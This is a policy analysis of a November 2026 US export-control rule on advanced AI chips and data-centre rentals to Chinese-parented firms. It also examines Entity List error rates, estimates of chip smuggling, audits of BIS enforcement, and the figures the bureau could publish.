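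The biggest change is for data-centre operators. A company that rents out computing power previously had little reason to learn who owned its customers' parent companies, but now it may need a licence because of who those owners are. Operators will have the same difficulty tracing owners as suppliers did under the Affiliates Rule. In discussing the May guidance, The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* argued that export controls are only as strong as the tracing of corporate structures behind them.

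The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which under US export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by failing to ask. A supplier that makes reasonable checks but is deceived is in a better position than it would be under the Entity List, where the licence requirement applies whatever the supplier knew.

The rule also tightens the foundry controls that BIS introduced after TSMC's chips were found in a Huawei processor. If a designer is neither approved nor authorised, and it or its ultimate parent is in a country to which advanced chip exports need a licence, the rule removes some of the ways to export its chips without one. A start-up in Singapore may therefore have to seek approval or a licence where a packager's transistor count would previously have been enough.

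This part of the rule should also settle a second argument from the spring. Some officials feared that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left foundries free to make advanced chips for Chinese companies. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, explained that the foundry controls depended on the Diffusion Rule for their legal basis. BIS also denied that this gap existed.

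### An example from Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre orders 1,000 H200 chips and plans to rent them all to a company in Singapore for AI training. The Singapore company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. None of the three companies is on the Entity List.

If the United States relied on the list alone, the supplier would check the names against it, find no match and ship the chips. BIS could stop the arrangement only by listing someone. Listing the customer would probably not be enough, because BIS did not regard renting computing power as an export. BIS would have to list the data centre, whose only connection with China might be this customer.

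Under the November rule, the supplier needs a licence for two separate reasons. The chips are going to Malaysia, and they will provide about 15.8 million units of TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. The table shows what happens if the facts change.

| Change to the example | Entity List alone | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| The customer changes its name | No licence needed | Licence needed for both reasons |
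| BIS lists the Shenzhen parent | No licence needed unless the parent is a party to the sale, for example through an agent | Licence needed for both reasons |
| The customer rents only 500 of the chips | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the country |
| The data centre belongs to an American company | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the customer |
| The data centre is in Japan | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the customer |
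| The data centre is in Japan and the customer rents only 500 chips | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| The parent moves its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the country, but not because of the customer if the move is genuine |

The last change exposes a weakness in any test based on headquarters, because a company can move its head office and keep the same founders, engineers and customers. The test would also have missed Megaspeed, whose owner is in Singapore. For companies like Megaspeed, BIS has to rely on the country requirement or on what it knows about their customers.

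### Harmless companies and the licence process

Like the Affiliates Rule, a category based on headquarters automatically covers new subsidiaries, whatever their names. Officials also do not have to prove anything about a company's conduct, which is the slowest and most error-prone part of a listing.

For the same reason, categories restrict many companies that would never misuse a chip. A Chinese-owned film studio in Singapore that rents 1,000 chips to make animations needs a licence, just as a military contractor's subsidiary does. The requirement depends only on where the studio's parent has its headquarters, so the studio has no false accusation to rebut.

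The studio can apply for a licence, which has some advantages over petitioning for removal from the Entity List. Nobody has publicly accused the studio of threatening US security, so its other customers have no reason to leave. BIS reviews applications for data centres like the one the studio uses case by case, whereas most companies on the Entity List face a presumption of denial. Officials can also attach conditions to a licence, such as a ban on letting other companies use the chips, so they can approve a sale they would otherwise refuse.

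But the studio depends on its supplier or data centre to apply for the licence, and that company may prefer a customer that involves no paperwork. A licence covers only the transactions it describes, so the studio may need new ones as it grows. A company on the Entity List can hope to be removed permanently, but a subsidiary of a Chinese company stays in the category unless someone else buys it or its parent moves its headquarters.

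The value of this remedy depends on how quickly BIS can process applications. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported licensing bottlenecks, staff losses and a lack of policy direction at the bureau. Seven months later the new rule gave it more work. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). If most of them need at least one licence and BIS takes many months over each, case-by-case review could have much the same effect as refusal for a business with a deadline to install its servers.

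Categories can also produce results that have little to do with danger. Under BIS's January 2026 rule, a US exporter's application to sell chips like the H200 to a company in China could get case-by-case review if the sale met certain conditions. An application to sell them to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial, although US officials could inspect the chips much more easily there.

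### Objections to the rule

The government issued the rule without prior notice, using its powers under the 2018 Act, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association criticised the Diffusion Rule as poorly calibrated and complained that officials had not formally consulted the industry (SIA, 2025). The complaint about consultation applies to the November rule too. The usual argument against advance notice, that buyers would stockpile chips, is weaker for data centres that already have them.

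The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS therefore has to answer suppliers' questions about a text it did not draft, though this does not affect the merits of the controls.

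The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the government makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If officials tried to penalise an operator for such a project, the operator could cite the advice that BIS gave in 2009 and 2014.

The government mainly defends the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can train the same model by renting one, so a control on sales alone leaves an obvious gap. This argument is persuasive as policy, but it does not fully answer operators that built data centres and signed contracts while BIS's published position was that renting was not an export. The 90-day period gives them some relief, though it may be too short for operators with multi-year contracts.

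Malaysia has the most at stake among the five countries, having attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), but he also wanted the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). By 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His position could affect how willingly Malaysia helps with inspections, though it does not change what suppliers must do under US law.

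Malaysia also says it lacks the information to help. In July 2025 it tightened its own rules on exporting American AI chips and threatened violators with legal action (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025)). But Johari told parliament that the authorities did not have proper records of who was buying the chips, and he asked Washington for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). Even a rule based on categories requires somebody to keep a list of names, because customs officers and inspectors need to know which buildings to visit. The United States could share such a list privately, without accusing the companies on it of anything.

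### Lists of approved buyers

A government can also keep a list of approved buyers. Under BIS's "validated end user" programme, which Pagano wants used more widely, approved foreign companies do not need individual licences. In October 2024 BIS extended the programme to data centres (BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024)). Export Compliance Daily reported that the host country's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure.

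As with the foundry controls, a company unknown to BIS has to wait. The evidence is also likely to be better than for an Entity List decision, because an applicant has a reason to open its records and knows what it has to show. A company that officials are secretly considering for the list cannot correct their mistakes.

The burden again falls mainly on small or new companies, which may be unable to pay for audits or persuade their host government to give assurances. Approval can also go out of date, because an honest operator may later change owners or customers. Officials would need to repeat their checks. Otherwise, a dishonest company could do more harm with approval than without it, because suppliers would trust it.

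### Checking where a chip is

A technical check could show whether a chip has left the place where its buyer promised to keep it. In one design, a server at a known location sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with a message signed by a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied its key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has moved, because a busy network also delays signals. Officials would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to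 inspect the data centre. Otherwise they would accuse honest operators who have poor connections.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported advanced chips. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose them. The checks would help most against smuggling, where officials now depend on visits and shipping records. They would not help with the customers that the November rule targets, because a location check can't show whether a local hospital or a company in Shenzhen is renting a chip in Malaysia.

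## What can be measured about errors and evasion

BIS has not published an error rate for the Entity List, and outsiders lack the information to calculate one. They have to rely on related evidence, such as government audits, estimates of how many chips reach China illegally, and studies of what happens to companies after BIS lists them. This evidence helps them judge export controls as a whole, but they cannot use it to count the harmless companies on the list or the dangerous ones missing from it.

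### What an error rate would require

A list has two error rates: the share of listed companies that are harmless and the share of dangerous companies that are not listed. To measure them, a researcher would need an agreed test of what makes a company dangerous, a sample of listed and unlisted companies, and accurate information on whether each company in the sample meets the test.

The legal test for listing is a poor way to judge whether a listing was an error, because it covers companies that merely pose a risk. A test based on conduct, such as whether a company passed on controlled chips without permission in the past three years, would give clearer answers. But the two tests can give different results. Listing Megaspeed might be correct under a test of risk but an error under a test of conduct, unless someone showed that its chips had gone to an unauthorised user.

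Listed companies are easy to sample. If a reviewer examined 200 randomly chosen entries and found 20 wrong, the error rate for the whole list would be about 10 percent, give or take four percentage points. Unlisted companies are much harder to sample because so few are likely to be dangerous. If one in 100 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 would contain only about two dangerous companies. The reviewer would need to sample thousands, or sample only companies that buy large numbers of advanced chips, in which case the result would not apply to other buyers.

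Even a reviewer with access to intelligence files and sales records would leave some cases undecided. If 20 of the 200 entries were wrong and another 40 were undecided, the error rate in the sample could be from 10 to 30 percent.

### Counting additions, removals and court wins

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that before 2018 BIS never added more than 25 Chinese companies to the Entity List in a year. Since then it has added an average of 140 a year, with a peak of 308 in 2024. The increase could mean that more companies were evading controls, that BIS got better at finding them, or that it lowered its threshold for listing. The pause in additions after October 2025 apparently had a diplomatic cause, so a fall in additions isn't a reliable measure of danger either.

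The number of removals probably understates the number of harmless companies on the list. Albertson and colleagues describe removals as rare and often due to clerical errors. A single agency can block a removal, and a small company may not know how to request one. Some removals do not correct an error, as when Sandvine reformed or China made an agreement about fentanyl. But these cases are too few to offset the harmless companies that are never removed.

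Court victories understate errors on the Entity List even more, because judges do not examine BIS's evidence. On the Pentagon's list, where they do, the success rate of lawsuits would overstate the share of all listings that are errors, since the companies that sue are likely to have unusually strong cases and some win because the procedure was unfair. The same applies to the success rates of petitions to the UN Ombudsperson and challenges in the EU courts.

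Counting the companies that BIS listed late, such as Nettrix, underestimates the number of false negatives because it leaves out every company that BIS has never found.

### An invented example

A fairly accurate screen can still flag more harmless companies than dangerous ones. In an invented example, 10,000 companies buy advanced chips and 100 of them are dangerous. Officials catch 90 percent of the dangerous companies and wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest. They therefore flag 90 dangerous companies and 198 harmless ones, so about 31 percent of the flags are correct.

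In general,

share of flags that are correct = (d × s) ÷ (d × s + (1 − d) × f),

where d is the share of buyers that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous buyers that officials catch, and f is the share of harmless buyers that they wrongly flag. The table changes one of these at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share correct | Dangerous buyers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
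| None | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Officials catch 99 percent of dangerous buyers | 99 | 198 | 33% | 1 |
| Officials wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless buyers | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| 200 buyers are dangerous | 180 | 196 | 48% | 20 |
| 10 buyers are dangerous | 9 | 200 | 4% | 1 |

Better detection greatly reduces the number of dangerous buyers missed but hardly improves the share of flags that are correct. Halving the rate of wrongful flags improves that share much more. Of the factors in the table, the number of dangerous buyers affects it most, which is also why screening ordinary bank customers produces so many false alerts. Officials can therefore raise the share of correct flags by first investigating groups in which diversion is more common, such as new data-centre companies with hidden owners.

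Officials can also check flagged companies a second time. If the second check were as accurate as the first and used independent evidence, it would confirm 81 of the 90 dangerous companies and only about four of the 198 harmless ones. About 95 percent of the resulting listings would be correct, but officials would miss 19 dangerous companies instead of 10. The second check would add little if both relied on the same mistaken report.

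### Audits of BIS

Nobody knows what share of real chip buyers is dangerous. End-use checks could help estimate it, but BIS has not chosen its targets in a way that allows this.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officials conducted 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). They rated 544 favourable. Another 38, or about 6 percent, showed signs of a violation. The remaining 94 were "unverified" because inspectors could not complete them.

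BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent had ended without a favourable rating. But most of that 20 percent were unverified cases, which may include harmless companies. BIS also has no random checks for comparison, so it cannot tell whether its staff choose targets better than chance.

The auditors found that the eight specialists who chose the targets used different methods. One looked at shipments up to a year old and another at shipments up to five years old. Most did not say whether they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and none carried out a risk assessment. The auditors concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improved compliance. They had reported similar problems in 2020.

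The records were also poor. Of 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's case system. For seven of them, the specialists could find no documents, not even the inspector's report. If BIS later used such a check as a reason to list a company, a reviewer would have little to examine. BIS agreed to write consistent procedures for nominating companies to the Entity List.

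A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. It found 642 checks on delivered goods and more than 9.3 million exports over five years, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most exports are outside its authority or pose little risk. That objection is fair, and the low rate does not show that BIS checked too few sensitive shipments.

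BIS's failures to follow up are harder to defend. It had left 99 of the 642 checks open, some for years, and 23 of those had never taken place. Managers learned of the open checks only through the audit. Staff had also failed to put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on an internal watch list, which alerts officials to examine later licence applications more closely. Some of these parties may be harmless, but BIS had found a reason to suspect them and did not act on it. BIS agreed with both of the audit's recommendations and added the omitted parties to the watch list, opened inquiries, or did both.

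Staffing is part of the problem. During the period of the Russia audit, BIS had only 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed abroad. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended a long-term workforce plan. Commerce agreed but said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further, and it had no update in May 2026.

### Estimates of diverted chips

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), the most recent full estimate of chip smuggling to China, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing capacity equal to that of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is the median estimate, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing capacity in China.

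Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25 percent influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

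For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The first estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. For the same known cases, a rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. Two cases also make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips reached China.

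The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000, but its closeness to the CNAS figure is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI based its grey-market estimate on the CNAS model.

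Customs data provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but countries may also classify the same goods differently or record a different country of origin, and not every server contains restricted chips.

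Documented shipments are much smaller. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

None of these totals can be converted into a number of false negatives, because one large company might divert as many chips as hundreds of small sellers. Supermicro is American, so it could not have been on the Entity List. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it would not show whether a smuggler had switched to renting.

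### Effects on listed companies and their suppliers

Researchers usually study the effects of a listing by comparing how listed companies and similar unlisted ones change over the same period. If a listed company's revenue falls by 30 percent while similar unlisted companies' revenue falls by 10 percent, researchers attribute only the 20-point difference to the listing. This works if both groups would have changed in the same way without the listing.

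Albertson and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE used this method on 149 listed Chinese companies. They found that, on average, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. They found no significant effect on solvency, the ability to meet long-term debts, and concluded that listing makes companies smaller but does not generally put them out of business.

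The study had enough data for only about one in eight of the Chinese companies on the list, and it required at least three years of figures after listing. Companies that closed or stopped reporting soon after listing would therefore be missing, so the study could easily underestimate the risk of failure.

They also could not see whether a listed company had moved its business to a new or related one. If Sugon lost a contract and Nettrix won it, Sugon's revenue would fall even if the same engineers did the work. Some of the 58 percent could therefore reflect evasion, which would make a listing look more effective than it was.

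Listing also hurts American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied 156 suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict. They lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total.

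The same study has the best evidence that suppliers avoid unlisted companies. It compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. After a customer's listing, affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Many of the customers they avoided were probably harmless, but the study cannot establish how many, since some may have been affiliates or intermediaries of listed companies.

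The listed companies partly made up for their losses by finding new Chinese suppliers and buying more from existing suppliers outside the United States, so a break with an American supplier does not show that the listed company went without the goods.

Findings on how listing affects companies' research are mixed. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The decline came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors, which suggests that lost collaboration mattered more than lost equipment. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending among listed companies between 2015 and 2022, either in total or relative to company size.

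By contrast, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, a study of publicly traded Chinese manufacturers, found that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after listing. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise without any increase in research spending. If a company's revenue fell by 14 percent and its research budget stayed the same, its research intensity would rise by about 16 percent.

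### Business losses and access to computing

None of these studies measured access to computing power. A listed company could lose half its revenue and still rent enough chips abroad to train a large model. Another could keep its customers but lose the servers it needs for military research. Listing the first company would look like a success in financial data, although listing the second would come closer to what BIS wants.

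The MITRE study's timing also limits what it can show about AI chips. Its data end in 2024 and it needs three years of figures after listing, so it mainly covers companies that BIS listed by about 2022. The China-wide licence requirement for the most advanced chips began in October 2022, so a listing after that date probably affects a Chinese company's access to those chips much less than it affects the company's revenue.

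A better study would add up the computing power each company and its affiliates own and rent, before and after listing, and compare the totals with those of similar unlisted companies. Chip suppliers and cloud providers have much of this information. BIS will get some of it from licence applications under the November 2026 rule, though only for data centres that need a licence.

### What BIS could publish

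A 2025 law requires the Department of Commerce to report annually to congressional committees on end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. BIS could publish yearly totals from these reports and add a few other figures.

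| Figure | What it would help to measure | Risk to sources |
|---|---|---|
| Removal requests granted, refused and pending, with waiting times | How the committee treats companies that ask for removal | Low |
| Removals by reason, such as error, reform, closure or diplomacy | How many removals corrected a false positive | Low, since the names are already public |
| End-use checks by region, result and method of selection | How well BIS chooses its targets | Moderate if a category contains only a few companies |
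| Median time from first suspicion to listing | How long false negatives last | Low if BIS combines a year's cases |
| Results of an independent review of randomly chosen entries | The share of entries that are wrong | Low if BIS publishes only percentages |

BIS could also run some of its end-use checks on randomly chosen companies that receive advanced chips. It carried out nearly 3,000 checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. If it made 150 of a year's checks random and found no violations, the true violation rate among recipients of advanced chips would probably be below 2 percent. If it found violations in 15 of them, the rate would be around 10 percent, and BIS would have reason to think it was missing many diverters.

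BIS rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, partly because a fixed number might encourage staff to rush. Random selection would not require more checks, but it would take about 150 visits a year that officials could otherwise make to companies they already suspect. That is a significant loss for an agency with so few inspectors, but BIS could start with a smaller share.

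Reviewing the entries would cost less, because an independent reviewer with access to the classified evidence could use BIS's existing files. Publishing the share of unsupported entries in a sample of 200 would not reveal to a smuggling network how officials had found it. The reviewer could also send BIS the names of the companies with unsupported entries, so that the committee could reconsider those entries without waiting for a request.
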